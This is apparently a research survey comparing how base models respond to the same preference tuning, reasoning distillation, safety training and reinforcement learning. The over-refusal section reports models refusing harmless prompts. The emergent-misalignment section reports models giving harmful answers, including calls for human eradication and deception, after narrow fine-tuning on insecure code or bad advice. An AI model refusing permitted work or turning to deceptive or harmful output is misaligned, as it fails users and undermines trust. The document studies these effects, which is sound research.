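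An older comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result. It tested both algorithms on five datasets, starting from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2. PPO trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then uses it to score the main model's own responses. PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points, and it takes more compute.

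After tuning each variant, Meng and colleagues also found that many offered no advantage over DPO. The exception was their own method, SimPO, which beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on four starting models in AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges responses to general requests. On GSM8K, however, SimPO was about level with DPO on two of the four models and 5 to 7 points behind on the other two. So part of the disagreement with Li over SimPO may come from the choice of test.

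They disagree more sharply about side effects. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm does not matter on tasks outside the training data. But when Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 Instruct on preferences about general requests, its GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to between 43.9 and 67.4, depending on the algorithm. Li's finding may therefore hold only for narrow training on mathematics with a low learning rate.

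### Data and starting models

The preference data seems to matter more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO with 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a far larger difference than the gap between DPO and PPO. Meng and colleagues raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama 3 Instruct from 40.3 to 48.2 by having a better reward model choose the winning and losing responses. That is above the 44.7 that SimPO had reached with the original pairs.

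Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, reached the same view with two true base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. They wanted models trained on preferences about Reddit summaries to also summarise news. On Llama, DPO had a 78.5% win rate against human-written news summaries when a larger model supplied the preferred responses for the news articles, and at most 68.5% with any other arrangement of the data. With the larger model's responses, plain SFT beat DPO by 4.9 points on Llama but trailed it by 1.7 points on Olmo, a small hint that the best algorithm depends on the base.

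Ivison and colleagues found a larger interaction when they applied their recipes to Llama 3 8B without changing the settings. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO lowered the average score by 0.4 points on the Llama 2 model and by 6.9 on the Llama 3 model, whose reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. One failed run with settings chosen for another model doesn't show that Llama 3's pretraining caused the larger drop.

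The best evidence that bases respond differently to these algorithms comes from Meng and colleagues, who gave the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B base models the same SFT and preference data and tuned each algorithm. On GSM8K, KTO finished 16.8 points above DPO on Mistral but only 0.3 above it on Llama, an interaction of about 16.5 points. They warn that mismatched chat templates may have affected their GSM8K scores, so this result needs the same formatting check as Li's. It also needs more seeds.

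## Distilling one teacher's reasoning into several bases

In distillation, a *teacher* model writes text and a *student* model learns to imitate it. To compare bases, researchers sample solutions from the teacher, including the long reasoning before each answer. They usually discard solutions with wrong answers or messy text, then fine-tune every student on the remaining solutions, called *traces*, and test them all the same way. The training is ordinary SFT, so each teacher's traces form one column of the grid.

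### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The first well-known case came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model and six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from a checkpoint partway through R1's training. It kept only the correct answers, then dropped any of these that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It trained all six smaller models on the combined set for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning.

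The starting models were of three kinds, though DeepSeek calls them all base models. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Starting model | Kind | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematical base | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematical base | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
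| Llama 3.1 8B | General base | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General base | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General base | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models are the best-matched pair. Qwen finished 5.1 points ahead on AIME, or about one and a half of its 30 questions, and 3.7 points ahead on MATH-500. The two were level on science, and Llama was slightly ahead on code. These gaps are small given that only the Qwen base had extra mathematical pretraining. The 32B Qwen and 70B Llama models finished even closer together, but the 70B model had more than twice as many parameters and Meta had already post-trained it.

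DeepSeek also gave each student its own learning rate. Its results table has no scores from before distillation, so we can't calculate how much each student gained.

### Eleven teachers and five bases

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested a much larger grid of 11 teachers and five students. All the students were true base models. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times, producing three sets of solutions, and the researchers trained each student separately on each set. They tuned the training settings for each student and kept wrong answers in the data.

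The table gives each student's average over the three sets and four competition-mathematics tests, with the teacher's own score for comparison.

| Teacher | Own score | Tokens per trace | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 92.3 | 10,900 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91.2 | 12,600 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 22.0 |
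| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 12,100 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.3 | 2,600 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 87.3 | 13,100 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 85.2 | 9,100 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 83.4 | 3,800 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 24.4 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.5 | 10,500 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 82.3 | 8,800 | 72.2 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 23.7 |
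| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 72.7 | 3,600 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Magistral Small | 71.0 | 11,000 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 30.6 | 22.8 |

The strongest teacher, Qwen3 30B Thinking, was not the best for any student, although it came within 0.2 points of the best teacher on Qwen3 14B. The same can happen outside mathematics: in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher produced the weakest student, and a mid-ranked teacher produced the best. But stronger teachers are not generally worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared two Gemma 2 teachers for Qwen2.5 students, and the larger teacher was as good or better on four of five tasks.

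In Yang and colleagues' table, most teachers that were good for one base were good for all five. Once we subtract each student's average, the average effect of the teacher accounts for 92% of the remaining variance. The other 8% comes from noise and the interaction between teacher and student. These results suggest that a teacher's effectiveness is not highly specific to the student, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

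There are exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 beat Qwen3 8B as a teacher by 2.5 points on Qwen3 14B and 1.6 on Llama, but trailed it by about 5 points on the other three students. Llama had the lowest average of the five students, so the pattern isn't simply that weaker students need weaker teachers.

Length may explain much of the difference between teachers. The three teachers whose traces averaged under 4,000 tokens gave the three worst results on four of the five students. Because the number of problems was fixed, their students also trained on much less text. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that GPT-OSS did badly because its reasoning was unfamiliar to the students. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) offers some support for length. It compared two versions of a Qwen3 8B teacher with nearly equal accuracy, and the one trained to reason more briefly gave a student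 that scored 2.1 points lower. (That method uses the teacher during reinforcement learning, so the evidence is indirect.)

### Measuring how well a trace fits a student

In instruction tuning, perplexity under the base was the best predictor of a dataset's effect. Yang and colleagues argue that traces a student finds very predictable have little to teach it, while very surprising ones are too hard to absorb. Their measure, the *Rank-Surprisal Ratio* (RSR), uses two numbers for each token of a trace:

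- The surprisal sₖ is −ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that the student gives to the token before training.
- The rank rₖ is the token's place in the student's list of possible next tokens, where 1 is the most probable.

RSR = Σ min(rₖ, 100) / Σ sₖ

A low ratio means a good fit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and ranks it second, the surprisal is 2.3 and the ratio is 0.87. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, because its surprisal is only 0.11. A token with probability 0.0005 and rank 80 has a ratio of 10.5, because it ranks so far down the student's list. The best traces therefore contain many tokens that rank near the top of the student's list but that the student would not usually choose.

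For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers by RSR and by the student's final score, then compared the two rankings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.86 in absolute value. It was 0.49 for average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and 0.23 for the teacher's own score.

As with perplexity, though, the correlation could reflect teachers that are good for every student. When Yang and colleagues calculated RSR with Qwen3 14B in place of the actual student, the correlation only fell to 0.79. Once we subtract the teacher and student averages from the published values for all 55 pairs, the correlation is −0.30 for RSR and −0.52 for average surprisal. It should be negative, since lower values mean a better fit, so fit seems to explain part of the small interaction. But without the Phi-4 teacher, the correlation is −0.56 for RSR and −0.32 for average surprisal,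 so we can't tell from these data which measure is better.

RSR's advantage may also be limited to mathematics. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used RSR to select traces for question answering with four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 students. RSR beat selection by plain likelihood in only three of eight comparisons.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) instead proposes measuring how often the student can finish a solution when given the first part of a correct trace. This tests whether the student can use the reasoning, which neither surprisal nor rank measures directly.

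### Rewriting traces in the student's style

If familiarity drives the gain, rewriting a trace in the student's own style should help even when the answer stays the same. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with 5,000 examples of coding work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Wang trained another Qwen model to write reasoning that leads to a given answer, in the style of Qwen's own traces. One student learned from Fable 5's reasoning and answers, and another from the same answers with Qwen-style reasoning. The second student scored higher on two tests of writing short programs, with 68.3 against 64.6 on HumanEval+ and 59.5 against 52.4 on MBPP+.

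The HumanEval+ gain is weak evidence because it amounts to six of 164 problems, with one run per condition. During training, the first student's score also fell from 66.5 to 33.5 and then recovered to 64.6. The MBPP+ gain is more convincing because it appeared at all five checkpoints.

Even if the gain is real, familiarity may not be the cause. The Qwen model had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, so its traces may have been more direct than Fable 5's. Wang acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate style from other differences. Wang also notes that Qwen3.5's mid-training is widely said to have included a lot of text from Claude models, so Fable 5's style may have been familiar too.

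Li and colleagues used training text closer to the student's own writing. They had another model revise the student's draft solutions, then trained the student on the revisions. With Qwen3-8B, this gave a score of 68.6 on 2Wiki, a question-answering test not used for training, compared with 48.3 when the other model wrote without seeing the draft. Training on the best of the student's unedited drafts gave only 57.7, even though these should be the most familiar text. The student seems to benefit from familiar reasoning only if another model also improves its content.

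*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a student model to show traits such as concern for animal welfare. With the content matched, training on text written by the student preserved more of the student's accuracy on science questions, but training on text written by the teacher instilled the trait more strongly.

These results make it plausible that familiarity contributes to the gain, but none shows that it is the main cause. A better test would be to rewrite the same traces in both Qwen's and Llama's style and train both bases on each version. If familiarity matters, each base should do relatively better with its own family's style. If both bases gain equally from Qwen-style traces, those traces are probably just better written.

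### When teacher and student share a family

A teacher and student from the same family may share pretraining data, a tokenizer and habits of expression. This could give one base an unfair advantage in a grid. If every teacher is a Qwen model, for example, a Qwen student may score high only because it resembles its teachers.

In Yang and colleagues' grid, the advantage appears to be small. On average, the five Qwen teachers beat the three other teachers with long traces by 2.6 points on the Qwen students and by 1.2 on Llama. The difference of 1.4 points could easily be noise, particularly with only one Llama student. Llama also did worse with Nemotron Super, which is built on Llama 3.3, than with four of the five Qwen teachers.

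A shared model family isn't enough to make a good teacher either. Wang also trained the Qwen3.5 student on reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest Qwen model available to him for this purpose. The resulting student scored 47.0 on HumanEval+ and 24.6 on MBPP+, well below the student taught by Fable 5.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, used instruction-tuned models from a single family, Qwen2.5. The teachers had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the student had 0.5 billion. After training on the hardest fifth of GSM8K's problems, the student scored 39.4, 42.0 and 42.4 with the three teachers in order of size. With the easiest fifth, it scored 41.8, 44.0 and 43.2. The smallest teacher produced the lowest score both times, but the other two were too close to rank. On the hard problems, the largest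 teacher's traces were also the easiest for the student to predict, so a stronger teacher's traces aren't necessarily harder to predict.

### What equal scores would show

If two bases score the same after distillation from one teacher, neither base's pretraining kept it from reaching that score with those traces. The bases may still have known different things beforehand, since the traces could have taught one base what the other had learned in pretraining.

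The gap between bases was much smaller when students trained on more data. With 5,000 traces selected by RSR, Yang and colleagues' Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B students scored 86.6 and 63.6 on MATH-500, a gap of 23 points. DeepSeek's students of similar size, trained on 800,000 examples, were 3.7 points apart, even though the Qwen base was the math version. The two studies differ in other ways, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern within their own. When they pooled 55,000 traces from all 11 teachers, Llama's average over the four tests rose from 28.5 to 41.5, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose only from 53.2 to 54.2. They suggest that Llama needs more data because it saw less reasoning in pretraining.

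DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so this recipe resembles a small mid-training run and can teach a base a lot beyond how to use what it already has. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 after distillation. A high score after distillation is therefore poor evidence that the base already had the ability.

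Students can also get equal scores because a benchmark is too easy to separate them. The 32B Qwen and 70B Llama students both scored about 94 on MATH-500, but the Llama student scored 3.1 points higher on GPQA Diamond.

Researchers can train each base on increasing numbers of traces, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and plot the scores. Two bases may need very different amounts of data to reach the same final score. If one needs ten times as many traces as the other, its pretraining probably prepared it less well for this kind of reasoning, provided that the researchers have tuned the settings for both bases and ruled out differences in size and answer format as the cause.

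## Training several bases on the same safety or misalignment data

Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, so researchers need to measure how often it complies with each kind. Compliance should be low on harmful requests, such as those in the AdvBench test, and high on harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Refusing these harmless requests is called over-refusal. Researchers test for it with XSTest-Safe, a set of 250 such prompts, and the similar OKTest.

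A model's rate of unsafe responses and its rate of refusing harmless prompts are each misleading without the other. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, to refuse harmful political requests. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%.

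### Why to start from a true base

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured both rates for four companies' own assistants.

| Assistant | Complies with harmful requests (AdvBench) | Complies with harmless requests (XSTest-Safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 93% |

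Extra safety data could change Mistral's assistant much more than Gemma's, so Kim and Kim started from the base models instead. This removes the effect of the companies' own post-training recipes, but not the effect of any refusals in the mid-training data.

### Four bases and 256 safety examples

Kim and Kim fine-tuned the four corresponding bases on 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and 256 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They used the same settings for every base and trained with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in four bits.

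The 256 responses came in several versions. The standard version opens with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and explains why the request is harmful. Another version keeps only the explanation. After training on the standard version, Llama complied with 39% of the XSTest-Safe prompts and Mistral with 49%. After training on only the explanations, Llama complied with 71% and Mistral with 75%.

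Removing the refusal sentence added 32 points on Llama and 26 on Mistral, so the main effect of the recipe is 29 points. Mistral's average over the two recipes is 62 and Llama's is 55, so the base effect is 7 points. The interaction is 32 − 26 = 6 points. The recipe effect is also larger on Llama in log-odds (1.34 against 1.14). But with 250 prompts and one run per cell, the interaction has a standard error of about 6 points even before counting variation between seeds, so it could easily be chance.

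Adding Gemma and Qwen, and the results from OKTest, makes chance look more likely.

| Base | XSTest-Safe, standard | XSTest-Safe, explanation only | Difference | OKTest, standard | OKTest, explanation only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% | +32 | 41% | 60% | +19 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 75% | +26 | 55% | 77% | +22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 68% | +24 | 51% | 69% | +18 |
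| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 65% | +28 | 55% | 76% | +21 |

Llama benefited more than Mistral on XSTest-Safe but less on OKTest. On XSTest-Safe, the recipe accounts for 91% of the variance among the eight cells, the base for 7.5% and the interaction for about 1%. The recipe effect is 27.5 points, compared with an 11-point gap between the best and worst bases.

The improvement came with little loss of safety. None of the eight models complied with more than 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, or more than 6% of those in a second test, MaliciousInstruct. Kim and Kim also ran four tests that include jailbreaks, which disguise or reframe a harmful request. On every base, the model trained on explanations complied slightly less often, on average, than the one trained on standard refusals.

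The refusal sentence seems to do harm partly because it is a fixed opening. When Kim and Kim instead put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, compliance on XSTest-Safe still fell by 11 to 27 points, depending on the base. In another experiment, they added the refusal sentence only to training examples containing one chosen word, such as "steal". All four bases learned the same kind of shortcut, complying less often with harmless requests containing that word, for all five words tested. Some other words were affected too. Llama's compliance on harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was "drug" or "kill".

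### Where the bases diverge

Kim and Kim also trained the bases on refusals without explanations, and the bases behaved less alike when the number of refusals rose from 256 to 2,048. These are the rates at which the bases complied with harmless requests.

| Test and number of bare refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest-Safe, 256 | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
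| XSTest-Safe, 2,048 | 16% | 41% | 40% | 20% |
| OKTest, 256 | 44% | 53% | 56% | 51% |
| OKTest, 2,048 | 20% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

Averaged over the two tests, the extra refusals lowered compliance by 28 points on Llama and 22 on Qwen, but only 14 on Gemma and about 12 on Mistral. With 2,048 refusals, compliance on both tests was at least about 20 points lower for Llama and Qwen than for Gemma and Mistral, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain.

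This is better evidence of an interaction than anything in the smaller experiment, but the interaction may not come from pretraining. Kim and Kim used the same learning rate and ten passes through the data for every base, so the larger set increased both the number of training steps and the share of refusals. These settings may also have been too aggressive for Llama and Qwen.

Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Removing the refusal sentence raised XSTest-Safe compliance more on larger Qwen bases (25 points at 3B parameters, 28 at 7B and 37 at 72B), but less on the larger Llama base (32 points at 8B and 25 at 70B).

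### FalseReject on five bases

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) addressed over-refusal by adding training data. The prompts all look harmful but are harmless. Each response distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, answers the safe one in detail and warns about the unsafe one.

They fine-tuned five true base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. In one version of the experiment, the general examples came from Tülu 3's SFT data. In another, they came from OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and the FalseReject responses also included reasoning.

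They scored the models by a *useful safety rate*. For harmless prompts, this is the share of responses that comply fully or give a safe partial answer. For harmful prompts, it is the share that refuse or give a safe partial answer.

| Base | Harmless prompts, Tülu 3 only | Harmless prompts, with FalseReject | Harmful prompts, OpenThoughts only | Harmful prompts, with FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
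| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.1 | 95.6 | 66.9 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.4 | 97.1 | 43.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 98.7 | 29.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5 | 99.2 | 32.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 | 98.8 | 17.1 | 100.0 |

The harmless prompts come from FalseReject's own test set and the harmful ones from AdvBench. Tülu 3's data already contains safety examples, so the Tülu 3 columns don't compare safety training with no safety training. All five models trained only on Tülu 3 scored at least 99% on AdvBench, so adding FalseReject to Tülu 3 mostly reduced over-refusal.

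Training on FalseReject improved results on the harmless prompts by 26 points for the small Qwen base and 34 for the large one, and by 31 and 41 points for the small and large Llama bases. In both families, the larger model improved more, in log-odds as well as points. The effect of model family is less clear, because Llama 8B improved by 8 points more than Qwen 7B only because it started lower, and the two finished within half a point of each other. With two sizes per family and apparently one run per cell, these results are modest evidence that size matters, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and over-refusal among finished assistants.

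The near-perfect final scores exaggerate how alike the bases became. FalseReject teaches a cautious response that covers both readings of a request, and the useful safety rate counts a safe partial answer as a success for harmful and harmless prompts alike. A model that gave such a response to everything could score close to 100% on both. On OR-Bench, another group's test of over-refusal, adding FalseReject to the Tülu 3 data raised Llama 8B only from 44.6 to 64.7 and Qwen 7B from 53.3 to 77.5. There it was Qwen that improved more. (The OR-Bench scores for the two smallest bases are identical to two decimal places in both conditions, which suggests a copying error.)

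### When narrow harmful training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls for human eradication. They named this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear when the training code was secure or when the insecure code was framed as educational. Both models were already instruction-tuned.

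Turner and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to more model families and sizes, using harmful advice in place of code. The most systematic comparison of families is now by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, on prompts outside the domain of the training data. For each kind, they divided the increase in the rate of misbehaviour by the largest increase possible:

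shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A model whose rate rose from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.5. These are the averages over all the datasets.

| Family | Average shift of each model |
|---|---|
| Mistral | Ministral 3 14B: 0.565 |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.306 |
| Qwen | Qwen3 8B: 0.236; Qwen3 32B: 0.197; Qwen3.8 27B: 0.001 |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B: 0.220; Gemma 3 4B: 0.217; Gemma 4 31B: 0.079 |

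The four older Qwen and Gemma models had very similar scores, while the newest model in each family changed much less or barely at all. Mistral and Llama had higher scores, but with only one model from each, we can't tell whether the family or the individual model explains the difference. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect that loss.

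The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained with LoRA, which adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of that model's 64 layers because the other 48 use a different mechanism. They also used a single learning rate and seed throughout. All eight starting models were instruction-tuned, so even a real difference between families could come from the companies' post-training.

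### Insecure code on bases and assistants

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models, including some true bases, on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, a task that both bases and assistants can do, and another model scored each completion for alignment from 0 to 10.

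Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B scored significantly lower on both seeds after training on insecure code. Llama 3.1 70B and two true base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, did on only one. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends mainly on models above 200 billion, and because they tested no Llama model that large, their results provide little evidence about the effect of model family.

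Comparing a base with the assistant made from it could show whether post-training matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost an average of 3.74 points and its base only 1.82, as we'd expect if narrow training erases what earlier safety training taught. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that this forgetting may be mixed up with the spread of bad behaviour. But Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern, with the base affected on one of two seeds and the instruction-tuned version on neither. A true base has no safety training to forget, so if one is affected too, forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

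The choice of training data mattered much more than the choice of model. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned by their measure. Some of this misalignment was learned directly from the medical advice, since several of the test categories concern harm and safety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that wrong advice in each of several domains misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did.

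### Disagreements between judges

Most of these results depend on a language model deciding whether a response is a refusal or a misaligned answer. Kim and Kim checked their judge on Llama's responses after training on explanations. Compliance with XSTest-Safe was 71% by their strict criteria, 81% by looser ones, 79% by the classifier WildGuard, and 74% by human judgment. The score therefore varies by up to 10 points depending on how responses are judged, which is more than the interaction between Llama and Mistral.

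Their main finding held when GPT-5.1 replaced the original judge. Removing the refusal sentence still raised XSTest-Safe compliance by 22 to 32 points on the four bases, though the small rise in compliance with MaliciousInstruct almost disappeared. But GPT-5.1 applied the same strict criteria, which count a helpful answer as a refusal if it includes any disclaimer. Models trained on refusal sentences probably write more disclaimers, so a looser definition of refusal might shrink the recipe effect.

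A judge can also create a false difference between model families. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen assistants on harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the share of responses that the classifier Llama Guard called harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 5.1% to 6.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen models had begun to answer safety questions with incoherent text, often a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, so the larger rise is not good evidence that Qwen's safety is more fragile.

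Results also depend on the test questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K made it safer than the original assistant on one benchmark and less safe on another. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. On the same eight questions, Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across their eight models, even though other tests showed more discrimination. Before attributing a gap between bases to pretraining, researchers should read a sample of the responses from each cell and score them with a second judge that uses different criteria.

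### Pretraining or the data?

A small safety set produces broadly similar conduct on different bases, at least at the sizes Kim and Kim tested. Changing the recipe can affect conduct far more than changing the base. After Kim and Kim's standard recipe, the Mistral base complied with 1% of AdvBench's harmful requests, whereas Mistral's own assistant complied with 69%. Pretraining doesn't guarantee refusals, since Llama 3 8B responded safely to only 17% of harmful requests after training on OpenThoughts alone. This counts against the strongest version of alignment by default, which holds that even a careless recipe is enough to align a model.

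But 256 examples can hardly teach a model what is harmful across every subject, so the bases must have known much of this already. Kim and Kim tested this more directly on three of the bases, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, by putting five example exchanges in the prompt instead of training them. Three of the examples answered a harmful request safely. When the examples included explanations but no refusal sentences, the models complied with 72% to 81% of the harmless prompts in XSTest-Safe and at most 7% of harmful requests. The prompt also included an instruction to be safe, so the models didn't behave this way unprompted, but they could tell most harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training.

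FalseReject suggests the same thing. Its training prompts are all harmless, yet adding them to OpenThoughts raised the rate of safe responses to harmful requests to at least 97.7% on every base. The training responses discuss the dangers of unsafe readings of the prompts, so the models could have learned caution there, but they still had to recognise which new requests were dangerous.

The most plausible interpretation is that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge of what is harmful, and the safety data determines what the model does with that knowledge. The grids can't confirm the claim about pretraining, because all these bases learned from similar human text. Their pretraining data may also have included chatbots' refusals, in which case part of the apparent effect of pretraining would come from other companies' post-training.

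Emergent misalignment is harder to trace to pretraining, because most of the starting models had already been through a company's safety training. Pretraining on better examples of AI conduct did not prevent it in Tice and colleagues' experiments, where all four models became misaligned after narrow harmful training. To find out whether some model families resist it better, researchers could train several true base models on the same instruction and safety data, confirm that their refusal rates are similar, and then add the harmful examples.

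## Reinforcement learning with correct, weak and random rewards on different bases

In SFT and distillation, the training text can teach a model things it didn't know. In RLVR, the only information a model gets about its own answers is the reward. Researchers can make the reward gradually less informative, until it is random, and see which bases still improve. If a base improves with random rewards, the rewards can't have taught it which answers were right.

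### How GRPO works

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Suppose a training question asks for 12 × 13, which is 156.

1. The model writes several answers to the question. Here it writes four, which end in 156, 146, 166 and 146.
2. A program gives each answer a reward. If it rewards correct answers, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward (0.25) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.5). The results, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, are the answers' *advantages*.
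4. Training raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, in proportion to the advantages.
5. Clipping limits how far each probability can move before the model samples new answers.

For a token in an answer with advantage A, training tries to increase:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at a probability of 0.30 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.36 in a correct answer or falls below 0.24 in a wrong one. On the first update ρ is exactly 1, so clipping matters only when training makes several updates from one batch of answers. Some versions, such as the one in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training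 Added?* (2026), also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A base that never solves a problem therefore can't learn from it, which is why some of Qu's checkpoints gained nothing from reinforcement learning.

### Ten models and five rewards

Shao and colleagues trained ten models with five rewards. Seven were base models: Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5, each in 1.5B and 7B sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 7B. The other three were the instruction-tuned versions of the two Llama models and the SFT version of OLMo 2.

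The table defines the rewards and applies them to the four answers above, assuming that the model usually answers 146. The last column shows the gain on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 before training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | 156, 146, 166, 146 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the answer key | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | 0, 1, 0, 1 | +27.1 |
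| Incorrect label | It matches that most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 0, 1, 0, 1 | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 1, 0, 0, 1 (for example) | +21.4 |
| Format | It contains a box with something in it | 1, 1, 1, 1 (if all have a box) | +13.8 |

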